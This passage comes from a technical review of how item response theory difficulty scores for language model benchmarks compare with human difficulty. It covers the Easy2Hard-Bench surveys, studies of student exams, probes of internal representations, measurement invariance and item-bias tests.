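The discrepancy is zero when the scores and the majority agree, and otherwise it is the difference between the two scores. The averages are small because most pairs count as zero. Dividing them by the share of disagreements gives an average gap of about 0.4 in the pairs where the scores and the majority disagreed, which is large on a scale from 0 to 1.

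Ding and colleagues attribute the weaker results on ARC and Winogrande partly to the questions. It is easier to see how much reasoning an arithmetic problem takes than how hard a science fact or a one-step common-sense judgement is. Several students also complained that the ARC and Winogrande pairs were hard to compare.

*Easy2Hard-Bench* also asked GPT-4 Turbo to rate questions from 1 to 10. Its ratings matched the students' majority judgment on 92.2% of GSM8K pairs, 82.5% of ARC pairs and 77.1% of Winogrande pairs. On ARC and Winogrande, they matched more often than the IRT scores did, although the two comparisons left out different sets of close pairs. One model could thus predict the students' opinions by reading the questions about as well as scores based on many models' answers could. This makes sense if the students were also judging mainly by appearance.

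On a larger set of 2,000 pairs per dataset, GPT-4 Turbo's judgments of which question was harder matched the IRT scores on 83.6% of the pairs compared for GSM8K, 61.6% for ARC and 59.7% for Winogrande, where chance would give 50%. For ARC and Winogrande, GPT-4 Turbo's judgment of a question's difficulty is a poor guide to how often models fail it.

### Why the agreement figures are too high

Several choices made agreement with the students more likely. According to the appendices to *Easy2Hard-Bench*, the survey included only pairs of questions whose average accuracy on the leaderboard differed by more than 0.1. This excluded pairs of similar difficulty, which are the hardest to put in order.

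Ding and colleagues then dropped any pair whose scores were closer than the larger of their two standard deviations. For example, the sheep problem's score is 0.756 ± 0.329, and that of another GSM8K problem, about the lengths of three films, is 0.584 ± 0.232. The gap of 0.172 is smaller than 0.329, so this pair would be dropped. Dropping uncertain pairs is reasonable for testing confident predictions, but the result doesn't apply to a random pair of questions.

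The table shows how often difficulty scores and human judgements would put two questions in the same order if both followed bell curves with a known correlation.

| Correlation | All pairs | Pairs at least one standard deviation apart in score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 76% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 93% |

The real cut-off varied from pair to pair, so these percentages are only illustrative. They suggest that a correlation of about 0.5 could produce 74% agreement on well-separated pairs, and a correlation of about 0.8 could produce 94%.

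The greedy search is a more serious problem, because Ding and colleagues used the same human judgements to choose the models and to test the resulting scores. With thousands of models to choose from, a search can find some that happen to agree with the students on these particular pairs. A fairer test would choose the models using some of the questionnaires and measure agreement on the rest.

Still, the search probably doesn't fully explain the GSM8K result. The same procedure reached only about 74% on ARC and Winogrande, so it doesn't produce 94% agreement on every dataset. Most likely, models and people broadly agree about which GSM8K problems are much harder than others, although less closely than 94% suggests. On ARC and Winogrande, the scores disagreed with the students on about a quarter of the pairs even after this selection. Agreement would probably be lower still on random pairs,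 with models chosen without reference to the survey. Kordi and colleagues, who also used thousands of leaderboard models, found that human measures of difficulty differed substantially from their IRT scores.

Based on this check, someone who uses the scores to divide GSM8K into easy, medium and hard problems can expect the groups to make sense to a person. The check doesn't justify replacing human testers with a large set of leaderboard models in general, though Ding and colleagues suggest this may be possible for some tasks.

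### Six models from 2024

Ding and colleagues tested GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen1.5 110B. Newer models have long since overtaken all six, but the results can still show whether the difficulty scores predicted failures.

In general, accuracy fell as difficulty rose. On GSM8K, the gaps between models also widened on harder problems, with Claude 3 Opus's accuracy declining most gradually and Qwen1.5's most steeply. On ARC and Winogrande, the gaps stayed small at all difficulty levels. The standard tests for those two benchmarks require the probabilities a model gives to each answer, which the closed models did not provide.

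Ding and colleagues take the falling accuracy as confirmation of the difficulty scores. For GSM8K, ARC and Winogrande, the drop mostly shows that new models fail where other models of the period failed. The drop on AMC and Codeforces is stronger evidence about human difficulty, because those difficulty scores came from people. However, a Codeforces contestant must pass every test to solve a problem, whereas Ding and colleagues gave models credit for the share of tests they passed.

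Chess was the clearest exception. GPT-4 Turbo did best on the easier Lichess puzzles, but Claude 3 Opus did better on the harder ones, and its accuracy rose with difficulty over part of the range. Ding and colleagues suggest that Claude 3 Opus's training data may have included more chess.

Another possible explanation is that people and models saw the puzzles in different forms. A person on Lichess sees a board, while the models received the position and the preceding moves as text, along with a chess engine's evaluations of those moves. A puzzle that people find hard to see on a board may not be hard in this form, and the evaluations may have helped more on some puzzles than on others. The results can't distinguish between these explanations. In either case, a rating based on millions of human attempts ranked some puzzles in the wrong order of difficulty for this model.

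### Training on one level of difficulty

Ding and colleagues also used the scores to test whether training a model on easy problems makes it better at hard ones, and vice versa. They divided the training problems into seven groups by difficulty and added a group of the same size chosen at random. They trained a separate copy of a model on each group and tested every copy across the full range of difficulty. They then subtracted the results of the copy trained on random problems from those of the other copies to measure how much the choice of difficulty had helped or hurt.

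For AMC and GSM8K, Easy2Hard-Bench trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on correct solutions. Each group had about 372 AMC problems or 120 GSM8K problems. For Lichess, it used a small GPT-2 model already trained on a million real chess games.

Training usually helped most on problems of about the same difficulty as the training problems. On GSM8K, this benefit shrank as the training problems got harder. On both AMC and GSM8K, training on harder problems gave much worse results across the difficulty range than training on a random mixture. In the chess model, the benefits spread further across difficulty levels. Kordi and colleagues later found, similarly, that training only on easy or only on hard questions did not consistently improve results at every level.

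Ding and colleagues acknowledge that these experiments were preliminary. They trained only one copy on each difficulty group, so a lucky or unlucky run could look like an effect of difficulty. Each smooth map of the results interpolates between seven training runs and passes exactly through their results, including any noise. The GSM8K test set had only 359 problems. If these were divided equally into seven difficulty bands, each band would have about 51 problems, and an accuracy of 75% would have a standard error of about six percentage points.

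The groups also differed in more than difficulty. In the AMC data, the easiest group would consist mostly of problems from the junior contests and the hardest mostly of HMMT problems, which differ in topic and style. A model trained on HMMT problems may do better on other HMMT problems because they share topics and style. The GSM8K problems come from a single source, but many scores are so uncertain that neighbouring groups probably overlap in true difficulty. Repeating the training several times within a single contest would give a clearer answer.

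## Whether questions that are hard for people are hard for models

The student survey in *Easy2Hard-Bench* found that difficulty for people closely matched difficulty for models on GSM8K, but much less so on ARC and Winogrande. Other researchers have compared human and model difficulty on thousands more questions, and most found a positive but weak relationship. Its strength depends partly on how they measured human difficulty, because grade level, expert ratings, the share of students who fail and the time a person needs don't always match.

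Most of these studies report a rank correlation. At 0.3, people and models would put two randomly chosen questions in the same order about 60% of the time, where chance would give 50%. At 0.9, they would agree about 86% of the time. (Both figures assume that the difficulties follow bell curves.)

### Grades, ratings and lengths

Kordi and colleagues made the broadest comparison. They fitted a separate 1PL model to the leaderboard results for each of six datasets and compared the estimated difficulties with every human-oriented label they could find.

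| Dataset | Items | Models | Rank correlation with model difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (school science) | 1,170 | 5,611 | Weakly positive for every label |
| BBH (mixed reasoning tasks) | 5,250 | 4,354 | Question length 0.42 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 1,319 | 5,870 | Reasoning steps 0.49 |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) | 12,032 | 4,359 | Answer length −0.28, other labels mostly near zero or negative |
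| MATH (competition maths) | 1,324 | 4,437 | Answer length 0.56, reasoning steps −0.08 |
| MuSR (puzzles in long stories) | 756 | 4,433 | Answer length −0.13 |

The 0.56 for MATH is the highest figure in the main text, but it is doubtful. An appendix caption lists only the GSM8K and BBH figures as moderate correlations and describes answer length as consistently negative.

ARC has the richest labels, with school grades, expert ratings and types of thinking, but all of them were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for models. One third-grade question asks what happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it in the direction it is already moving. It was in the hardest tenth of questions for models, and large versions of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 both got it wrong. An eighth-grade question about the drawbacks of damming a river was in the easiest tenth.

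Kordi and colleagues conclude that models and people find different things hard. Their data support a narrower claim, because none of these labels records how many people answer a question correctly. Answer length isn't a measurement of people, and a grade shows when schools teach a topic. The same eighth-grade test can contain one question that nearly every pupil answers correctly and another that most pupils miss.

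For example, one MMLU-Pro question labeled as high school level is among the hardest tenth for models. It asks how many voters a pollster must survey for a 95% confidence interval with a margin of error of at most 2.5%. The usual formula gives 1,536.64, which the pollster must round up to 1,537, but 1,536 is also among the ten options. Many students would probably choose 1,536 too.

The selection of questions can also hide a relationship. The leaderboard uses only Level 5 problems from MATH, the hardest level, so the dataset's own difficulty rating is the same for every problem and can't correlate with anything. Some of the disagreement may also come from how the leaderboard tests models. The standard ARC test relies on answer probabilities, so a model can miss the question about the ball even if it would answer correctly in a conversation.

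The model-based scores did predict the average results of the Qwen3 models from outside the pool. They also barely changed when Kordi and colleagues refitted them on a random quarter of the pool (rank correlations of at least 0.998). But like Paquin and Jain's test on random halves, this refitting shows only that the pool was large enough.

*RIDE* used expert-style ratings instead of grades or lengths. Its 2,000 questions come from DeepMath, a collection of maths problems whose levels follow the Art of Problem Solving scale. These levels are also not success rates, but judgements of how much reasoning a problem needs. The rank correlations mentioned earlier, 0.34 for all 35 models and 0.28 for the Qwen models alone, used these levels as the human ratings. Since DeepMath consists mostly of hard problems, the correlation might be higher on questions with a wider range of difficulty.

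The 0.34 correlation comes from a fit to 35 real testers and 400 simulated ones. *RIDE* generated half of the simulated testers with a neural network trained on the real answers, and gave the other half random answers that matched each question's observed accuracy. *RIDE* says the simulated testers made the scores more robust, but the correlation without them was also 0.34 after rounding. Because the simulated answers are based on the real ones, they can't add new evidence about a question.

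The random answers may even explain the example behind *RIDE*'main argument for IRT over plain accuracy. Two of its questions have the same accuracy, 37.14% (13 correct answers out of 35), but difficulties of 0.599 and 0.778. *RIDE* attributes the gap to four capable models that solved the first question and missed the second. That can't be the reason because, as explained earlier, a 1PL fit to a complete matrix ignores which testers succeeded. More likely, the random answers happened to be correct more often on the first question. With 400 simulated testers, luck alone would typically separate two such questions by more than 0.1 logits. The gap of 0.18 is also small compared with the uncertainty from 35 real testers, which is at least 0.34 logits for each question.

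### Exams with results from real students

Success rates from real students allow a better comparison. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses questions from the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), a Cambridge English reading test and the two parts of the SAT, a US college admission test. The difficulty of each medical question is based on the answers of more than 300 medical students. The SAT questions are labelled only as easy, medium or hard.

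They compared the students with 21 language models in two ways. In one experiment, each model was given a question and its correct answer and estimated how difficult the question would be for students. In the other, the models answered the exam questions themselves, and difficulty scores were calculated from a 1PL fit to their right and wrong answers. The figures are rank correlations with the questions' difficulty for the students.

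| Exam | Questions | Judging, average model | Judging, best model | Taking the exam, all 21 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USMLE | 667 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Cambridge reading | 793 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| SAT reading and writing | 1,338 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| SAT maths | 1,385 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.39 |

The match from taking the exam and the match from judging both average 0.28, although Li and colleagues describe the match from taking the exam as even worse. Judging does better when groups of models are compared. On SAT maths, averaging the judgements of the 14 best judges gave a correlation of 0.66, compared with 0.39 for the scores from all 21 models' answers. This comparison somewhat favours the judges, because the researchers used the student data to identify the best ones.

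The scores from taking the exam are imprecise because the models gave few wrong answers. About 500 of the 667 medical questions (75.6%) got correct answers from at least 19 of the 21 models, so they share just three 1PL scores, one each for 19, 20 and 21 correct answers. The differences between those three scores are mostly due to chance. This limits how closely the models' order could match the students', but it doesn't explain a correlation as low as 0.13. Even if all 500 questions had the same score, the correlation could reach about 0.75 if the two orders matched perfectly on the rest.

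More direct evidence of disagreement comes from the questions that students found hardest.

| Exam | At least 90% of models correct, all questions | At least 90% of models correct, hardest third for students | Most models wrong, easiest third for students |
|---|---|---|---|
| USMLE | 75.6% | 70.4% | 0.0% |
| Cambridge reading | 35.6% | 22.1% | 0.4% |
| SAT reading and writing | 45.5% | 25.5% | 0.0% |
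| SAT maths | 54.6% | 32.2% | 1.3% |

On the medical exam, models did almost as well on the hardest third of questions as on the exam as a whole. A plausible reason is that obscure medical facts are hard for students but may appear many times in a model's training data. On the other exams, the questions that students found hard were also noticeably harder for models. The last column shows that models often did well on questions that students found hard, but almost never failed on questions that students found easy. The ARC question about the ball is therefore probably not typical of how models do on ordinary exams.

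Stronger models weren't reliably better at judging difficulty. GPT-5 averaged 0.34 across the four exams, below GPT-4.1's 0.44. Li and colleagues also asked the models to answer as weak, average or strong students, but this usually changed their accuracy by less than one percentage point. A model asked to act like a weak student mostly kept giving correct answers.

They also report that models cannot tell which questions they will miss themselves, but the evidence doesn't show this. The models estimated how difficult each question would be for students. On average, a model rated a question it missed as harder than one it solved only 56% of the time. A model could know that it finds a question hard and still rate it as easy for students.

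In *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs*, Brant, Kühn and Pang (2026) found similar limits on Brazil's national high school exam. They asked ten models to rate 1,031 questions for which the exam's organizers publish IRT difficulties. The best models ranked the questions moderately well, but they systematically underestimated the difficulty and did worse on questions with diagrams or other images. The models received these images as text descriptions, so they probably lacked some of the information that students used.

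### Making models answer more like students

If models are too accurate to stand in for students, researchers can tell them which skills to lack. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration*, using 15 fraction problems that 536 middle-school students had answered. They split the subject into five skills, such as simplifying fractions and borrowing from a whole number. They gave a language model a written profile of the skills each simulated student had and lacked, and the model answered the test as that student.

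The best case was Gemini 3.0 Flash with reasoning. Its rank correlation with the students' 1PL difficulties was 0.24 without profiles, 0.86 when each skill was present or absent at random, and 0.90 when each profile was as common as it was among the real students. The typical error in difficulty fell from 6.31 logits to 1.30 and then to 0.90, which is still large enough to misplace many questions.

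These results come from only 15 items on a narrow topic, where experts had already identified the skills that matter. The last condition also took its mix of profiles from the same students whose results it was meant to reproduce. The random profiles are a better test of how the method would work on a new exam, because they need no student answers. But even random profiles specify what a student might not know, so they account for much of the resemblance to human students.

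Models don't always need such help to rank questions as people do. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier work in which GPT-3.5, a much weaker model, ranked questions by their difficulty for people with a rank correlation of 0.87. A weaker model makes more mistakes, and those mistakes can show which questions are harder. But its estimates were typically off by 1.90 logits on a test whose difficulties ran only from −2 to 2, so they were far from the right values even though their order was nearly right.

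Models and people can also match well on most items but differ greatly on a few. In *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026), a language model answered a 14-item questionnaire in the roles of invented people. Relative to the other 12 items, the two about malware were 1.8 logits harder for the model than for real respondents. The items were rated on a scale, so "harder" means that the model was less likely to choose the higher ratings. When an item is harder for one group than for another group of equal ability, psychometricians call this *differential item functioning* (DIF). On the other 12 items, the model's answers were more predictable than real people's.

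### Human and model difficulty inside a model

Researchers can also test what a model represents about a question's difficulty before it starts to answer. Lugoloobi and Russell trained their linear probes on 60 models with three sets of difficulty scores from *Easy2Hard-Bench*. The best probes reached correlations of 0.88 on AMC and 0.81 on Codeforces, which both have human-based scores, but only 0.58 on GSM8K, whose scores come from language models. Lugoloobi and Russell conclude that models represent difficulty for people better than difficulty for models.

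The datasets in this comparison differ in both the source of their scores and their questions. AMC ranges from junior contest questions to olympiad problems, whereas GSM8K contains only school word problems, and many of GSM8K's scores are very uncertain, so any predictor would probably do better on AMC.

*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) removed this confusion by using the same AMC problems for both measures. It compared the human scores with each model's success rate over repeated attempts. One of the models, GPT-OSS-20B, can be set to low, medium or high reasoning.

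| Rank correlation with | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | GPT-OSS, low | GPT-OSS, medium | GPT-OSS, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human difficulty, from a probe | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Human difficulty, from word counts | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Own success rate, from a probe | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Own success rate, from word counts | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.25 |

The probes still predicted human difficulty better. But a formula that used only the words in each problem reached 0.72 to 0.74, which supports the earlier suspicion that the wording reveals which contest a problem came from and that the contest largely determines the AMC score. The fall from 0.58 to 0.40 may have occurred because there were fewer differences in GPT-OSS's success rate to predict. Lugoloobi and colleagues ran it only five times on each problem, so its success rate could take only six values, and with more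 reasoning it presumably solved more problems on every attempt.

At every reasoning level, the probe trained on GPT-OSS's own results predicted its failures better than the human scores did, so a high correlation with human difficulty does not make human difficulty the better predictor of a model's failures. As reasoning increased, the correlation between the probe's predictions and human difficulty fell from about 0.65 to 0.45. GPT-OSS wrote longer reasoning on problems that people find hard, including ones it could reliably solve.

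Lugoloobi and Russell also followed a small model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, through reinforcement learning on maths problems, which raised its accuracy on a separate test from 64.7% to 76.2%. Probes for the human AMC difficulty scores stayed about as accurate or improved, while probes for the model-based GSM8K scores got worse in many layers, by up to half. Lugoloobi and Russell take this as a sign that difficulty scores from models become misaligned as models improve.

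That is plausible, since the GSM8K scores reflect the mistakes of older leaderboard models, which a better model no longer makes. But the two sets of scores again come from different questions. They also report that, across the saved versions from this training run, test accuracy tended to be higher when probes predicted human difficulty better (p < 0.001). Versions saved one step apart are nearly identical, so they provide much less independent evidence than that p-value suggests.

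### Human completion time

For long tasks, the time a person needs is often a more practical measure of difficulty than a success rate. *BRIDGE* (2026) compared this time with difficulty for models on three sets of tasks from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. The tasks take a person anywhere from a few seconds to many hours. *BRIDGE* fitted a 2PL model to AI models' results to estimate each task's difficulty, then fitted a straight line relating that difficulty to the logarithm of the human completion time.

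The line explained 81% of the variation in log time, a correlation of 0.9. Completion time rose by a factor of about 2.26 with each unit of difficulty, so a task that takes a person ten times as long was about 2.8 units harder for models on the scale of this fit.

This correlation is much stronger than those for exam questions, probably largely because the tasks vary so much in length. Almost any sensible measure of difficulty would separate a ten-second task from an eight-hour one. The correlation could be much weaker among tasks that all take about an hour. A long task also gives a model more chances to make a mistake, even if a person would find every step easy.

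*BRIDGE* used the line to estimate human completion times for tasks in other benchmarks, such as SWE-bench Verified, from models' results alone. These estimates assume that the same relationship holds for other kinds of work, and they are imprecise even for the original tasks. If the tasks' difficulties had a standard deviation of 2 units, a typical estimate would be off by a factor of about 2.2.

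### Which pool suits which purpose

A human pool is the natural choice for building an exam or for comparing a model with people. If only one medical student in ten solves a question, a model that answers it correctly has done something most students couldn't. A model pool can't show this. On the USMLE questions, an examiner could have learned almost nothing from its scores about which questions students would miss.

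The evidence favours using results from other models, or from the new model itself, to predict which questions a new model will fail. A probe trained on GPT-OSS's own results predicted its failures better than human difficulty did. Human scores are still useful if no model has attempted the questions. Even for the best model at judging difficulty from a question's text, agreement with real students was only 0.36 to 0.56.

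Human scores have an advantage for tracking models' progress over several years. Once nearly every model solves a question, model results can't show how hard it is, but students' results still can. Difficulty estimates from students who took the exam years ago also don't change when models memorize the questions. But placing models on a scale made from human answers assumes that the questions have the same relative difficulties for models and people. The medical questions suggest that this assumption, called measurement invariance, can fail badly.

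It is less clear which difficulty labels are best for choosing training data. Kordi and colleagues sorted the questions in each dataset by their difficulty for models and split them into tenths. They trained seven Qwen2.5 and Llama models on one tenth at a time and tested them on the other nine. Training helped most on questions about as hard as the training questions, and helped less as the difference in difficulty grew. Models trained on the easiest tenth of MMLU-Pro quickly got worse on the harder half. On BBH, training on the hardest questions made models less accurate on easy ones than they were before training.

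Earlier studies found that models trained only on easy questions do almost as well on hard questions as models trained on hard ones. Kordi and colleagues suggest that those studies got a different result from theirs partly because they sorted questions by human labels, so their "hard" groups included many questions that were easy for models. Kordi and colleagues didn't test this explanation by repeating their training with human labels. Some of their training sets were also very small, with about 76 questions for MuSR and 132 for GSM8K, so a lack of data may explain part of the poor transfer.

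Having scores from both people and models can help find faulty questions. A question that most people answer correctly and most models miss may have a wrong answer key or a format that confuses models, so it is worth reading before treating it as a weakness of the models. Such a search won't always find many faults. Kordi and colleagues read through the hardest tenth of GSM8K and found only five wrong labels, less than 4% of those questions.

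## Why a pool's difficulty score can be wrong for one model

Which of two questions is harder can differ between two models, just as it can between people and models. The 1PL rules this out. If two items have difficulties of 0 and 1, a tester's log-odds of success are θ on the first and θ − 1 on the second, so the first is one logit easier for every tester, strong or weak. Psychometricians call this fixed order *invariant item ordering*, which means that the curves of two items never cross, as *A Mokken Scale Analysis of the Last Series* explains.

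*Do items order?* (2020) objects that the Rasch model assumes this ordering before anyone has looked at the data, while the 2PL rules it out. *Construct Problems with Descriptive IRT* (Wright and Bock, 1996) gives an example from a spelling test in which 2PL curves cross. Average spellers found "tontine" and "incredulity" equally easy, but weak spellers did better on "tontine" and strong spellers did better on "incredulity". Both models still give two test takers of equal ability the same chance of answering each item correctly, so neither can describe two equally able language models with different strengths.

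### The model–item term

Adding one term to the 1PL makes room for such differences:

logit p = θ − b + ε

Here logit p is the log-odds of success, and ε (epsilon) is the *misfit* for one model on one item, the gap between how the model does on the item and what the pool's difficulty score implies. Suppose θ − b is 1, so the 1PL gives a 73% chance of success. If ε is −2, the log-odds are −1 and the real chance is 27%. For this model, the item's effective difficulty is b − ε, two logits higher than its score.

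A single wrong answer is poor evidence of misfit, because a model with a 73% chance of answering correctly still fails 27% of the time. Three successes in ten independent runs would be much stronger evidence, because such a model would get three or fewer only about once in 180 sets of ten.

The term ε also needs some restriction, because a separate value for every model-item pair could reproduce any response matrix and would predict nothing. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* gives every model and item a position on a two-dimensional map and subtracts the distance between them from the log-odds of a correct answer. A model is therefore more likely to answer a nearby item correctly than an equally difficult item farther away.

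### How the mix of the pool changes the score

Suppose two families of models have the same ability, 0, but family A solves one item 90% of the time and family B solves it 30% of the time. The item's difficulty is −2.20 when calibrated on family A alone and +0.85 when calibrated on family B alone. In a mixed pool, the 1PL matches the overall success rate, so the difficulty score depends on how many models each family contributes.

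| Family A's share of the pool | Overall success rate | Difficulty score | ε for family A | ε for family B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 78% | −1.27 | +0.93 | −2.11 |
| 50% | 60% | −0.41 | +1.79 | −1.25 |
| 20% | 42% | +0.32 | +2.52 | −0.52 |

The first pool's score predicts that a model from family B will succeed 78% of the time, but it succeeds only 30% of the time. No mixture gives the right score for both families, and a bigger pool doesn't correct the error. With 1,000 independent models in the 80:20 mixture, the standard error of the score is about 0.08 logits, but the score is still wrong by 2.11 logits for family B. On a public leaderboard, the mixture depends largely on which base models people choose to modify and upload.

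Human exams have the same problem. *A Cautionary Tale about Item Equating with Fluctuating Samples* (Royal and Raddatz, 2013) describes a professional exam whose candidates looked much like the previous year's in the usual demographic checks, but more of them were retaking the exam after failing it. This made many established item difficulties look unstable, so the psychometrician let those difficulties change. The whole scale shifted, and nearly everyone who had taken the exam before appeared to have got worse.

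### What sample independence promises

A pool's difficulty score shouldn't be wrong for one model under the group invariance that Baker describes. Hambleton and Jones limit that property to cases where the IRT model fits the data, but *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) lists it as an advantage of IRT without stating any condition.

The claim goes back to demonstrations like the one Wright presented in 1967 in *Sample-free Test Calibration and Person Measurement*. It used the answers of 976 beginning law students to 48 reading questions. Wright calibrated the test once on the 325 weakest students, who all scored 23 or lower, and again on the 303 strongest, who all scored 33 or higher. The two curves for converting scores into abilities were almost indistinguishable.

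This is good evidence that difficulty estimates can stay stable despite a large change in ability. But both groups were beginning law students taking the same admission test, not two kinds of test-taker who find different questions hard. Wright ruled out such differences by requiring that people and items have stable characteristics that "do not interact with each other", which means ε must be zero in the notation above. Linacre, in *Person-free and Item-free measurement*, similarly promises independence only from the particular sample drawn from a "homogeneous population". In a reply to Royal and Raddatz, the journal editor Richard Smith concludes from the shifting difficulties that their exam data didn't fit the Rasch model.

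Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, define this condition, measurement invariance, formally. For a right-or-wrong item, the definition becomes:

P(correct | θ, group) = P(correct | θ)

Test takers with the same ability must have the same chance of success, whichever group they belong to. The two families violate this requirement, since their chances are 90% and 30% at the same ability. Sühr and colleagues mainly argue against giving human tests to language models and treating the scores as measures of human traits, but they apply the same requirement to comparisons between models.

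Violations of parameter invariance cause minor bias under many conditions, according to Rupp's *Investigations of parameter invariance in IRT models*, which also calls the idea that IRT guarantees invariance a myth. Measuring the bias for particular models requires data on those models.

### Several skills behind one score

Suppose model X has an ability of 2 in mathematics and 0 in law, and model Y has the reverse. On a test with equal numbers of questions from each subject, both have an overall ability of about 1. Based on that overall ability, each should have a 50% chance of correctly answering a mathematics question of difficulty 1. X's actual chance is 73% and Y's is 27%, so ε is +1 for X and −1 for Y, with the signs reversed on law questions.

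A model's overall ability estimate also depends more on subjects with more questions. Sühr and colleagues note that MMLU has 1,763 law questions and 303 chemistry questions. An ability estimated from all of MMLU's questions will predict a model's results in law better than its results in chemistry.

The medical benchmark built by Luo and colleagues shows how uneven a strong model can be across its 11 separately calibrated topics. GPT-5 had the highest average ability, 2.57, and reached 2.96 on behavioural health and the nervous system. On communication skills it had only 1.05, while Kimi K2, which was much weaker overall, had 2.04. Using GPT-5's average for communication questions would overstate its ability by about 1.5 units. (The communication scale rests on only 31 questions, so the exact figures are uncertain.)

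### Exposure to the item in training

A model trained on a question may answer it from memory, which makes ε positive. If most of the pool was trained on it, the question will look easier than it is, and a model that wasn't trained on it will get a negative ε even if it does as well as its ability predicts at the question's true difficulty. This could explain the whole difference between families A and B.

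It is hard to tell from scores alone whether a question is easy or models have seen it before. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice benchmarks, reports that contaminated items have lower difficulty and lower discrimination. Memorization would produce that pattern, but *Excess Separability* (2026) points out that easy questions are also plausibly more likely to recur online.

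Unpublished questions make it possible to check whether a model has memorized a benchmark's public ones. *GIM* (2026) fixed its item difficulties after one joint calibration, then estimated each model's ability separately from 615 public and 205 private questions. Exposure to the public questions should raise the public estimate, but no model showed a systematic advantage on them. *GIM* describes a plan to review any future model whose two estimates differ by more than two standard errors. This would catch widespread memorization, but a handful of memorized questions would barely change an estimate based on 615 questions.

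### Different prompts and tools

A difficulty score also depends on the conditions under which the pool answered. Luo and colleagues told their models to reply with a single letter, used a low reasoning setting, limited each reply to 3,000 tokens and counted badly formatted answers as failures. A target model might instead be allowed to reason at length and run code. If this raised its log-odds of answering correctly by the same amount on every question, only its θ would increase. But running code makes long multiplication trivial and doesn't help a model recall the name of a nerve. A change in θ can't account for such differences between questions, so they appear as misfit.

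The scoring method can have a similar effect. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions* explains that an evaluator can compare the probabilities a model gives to either the option letters or the full text of the options. The same model can get different questions right under the two methods.

### A target far stronger than the pool

Even when ε is zero on every item, difficulty scores can be of little use for measuring a target model. Suppose the pool's abilities run from −1 to 1 and the target model's ability is 5. The target has a 98% chance of answering an item of difficulty 1 correctly, so its answer gives only about a fourteenth as much information about its ability as its answer to an item of difficulty 5 would.

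Difficulty scores are least reliable for items that almost nobody in the pool solved, and these are the items that could still separate strong models. If all 100 testers in a pool have the same ability and two of them solve an item, the standard error of its difficulty score is about 0.7 logits. One more lucky guess would lower the score by 0.4 logits. The pool's results may therefore rank easy and medium items well but give almost no information about the order of the items the target model might fail.

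*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tests whether transcripts of how a model solves items from the saturated part of a benchmark, rather than whether its answers are right, can predict its ability on the harder items.

### Why averages can look right

A common check on difficulty scores is to sort items into bands and see whether a new model's accuracy falls from the easiest band to the hardest. Scores can pass this check even when they are badly wrong for individual items. For example, if ε is +2 on half of the items in every band and −2 on the other half, accuracy still falls from band to band because every band has the same mix of errors.

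| θ − b in the band | Chance the 1PL gives | Real chance, half with ε = +2 | Real chance, half with ε = −2 | Accuracy in the band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 98% | 50% | 74% |
| 1 | 73% | 95% | 27% | 61% |
| 0 | 50% | 88% | 12% | 50% |
| −1 | 27% | 73% | 5% | 39% |
| −2 | 12% | 50% | 2% | 26% |

Accuracy falls smoothly from 74% to 26% across the difficulty bands because positive and negative misfits largely cancel within each band. Yet an item from the second-hardest band can be much easier for this model than one from the second-easiest band (73% against 27%). Accuracy falls less steeply than the 1PL predicts, which is a sign of these misfits, but a researcher who only checks that accuracy falls would miss it. Fitting a flatter curve to the averages would remove the sign without improving the order of any pair of items.

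### Testing items and groups

Item-fit tests check whether one curve describes an item for all testers. Wright recommends dividing the testers by total score, estimating each item's difficulty in each group, and checking whether the estimates agree within their errors. Linacre's method for two groups is to calibrate on the strong and weak testers separately, leave out items that everyone or no one in a group solved, and plot one set of difficulties against the other. The points should form a fuzzy diagonal line. The plot is more informative than a correlation between the two sets, which Rupp shows can miss differences between groups.

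Splitting the pool by ability, however, would not reveal the problem with the two families. They are equally able, so both halves would contain the same mix of families and give the same score of −1.27. Only a split by family would produce −2.20 and +0.85, so the researcher has to suspect that family matters before splitting the pool.

Tests for differential item functioning (DIF) start from such a division. The Mantel-Haenszel method matches testers on ability and compares their odds of success. Family A's odds are 9 to 1 and family B's are 3 to 7, a ratio of 21. The natural logarithm of 21 is 3.04, the distance in logits between the families' two difficulties. Another method adds the group to a logistic regression:

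logit p = β₀ + β₁θ + β₂g

Here g is 1 for testers in one group and 0 for those in the other. A β₂ clearly different from 0 indicates DIF. The groups can be almost anything. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026), for example, uses the languages of a translated benchmark as its groups.

Matching on ability is circular, because items with DIF distort the ability estimates used to detect DIF. Thissen, in *A Selective Intellectual History of Differential Item Functioning Analysis*, describes how Frederic Lord handled this problem when comparing Black and White examinees on 85 SAT items. Lord's first tests flagged 46 items. He then re-estimated the examinees' abilities from the 32 items that showed the least sign of a difference and tested all 85 again, and this time the tests flagged 38. Items used as the common reference are called *anchor items*, and removing suspect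 items from that reference is called *purification*. Purification works only if enough items function alike in both groups.

Groups of models that differ in training exposure are hard to find. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, tried to compare models released before and after each benchmark. In the 12-model data from the PSN-IRT study, nine of the 11 benchmarks had no model old enough to be certainly unexposed. A set of 69 models included some unexposed models for GSM8K, but they were few, old and weak. The estimated effect of exposure was +1.72 or −0.78 logits, depending on how the calculation weighted the items.

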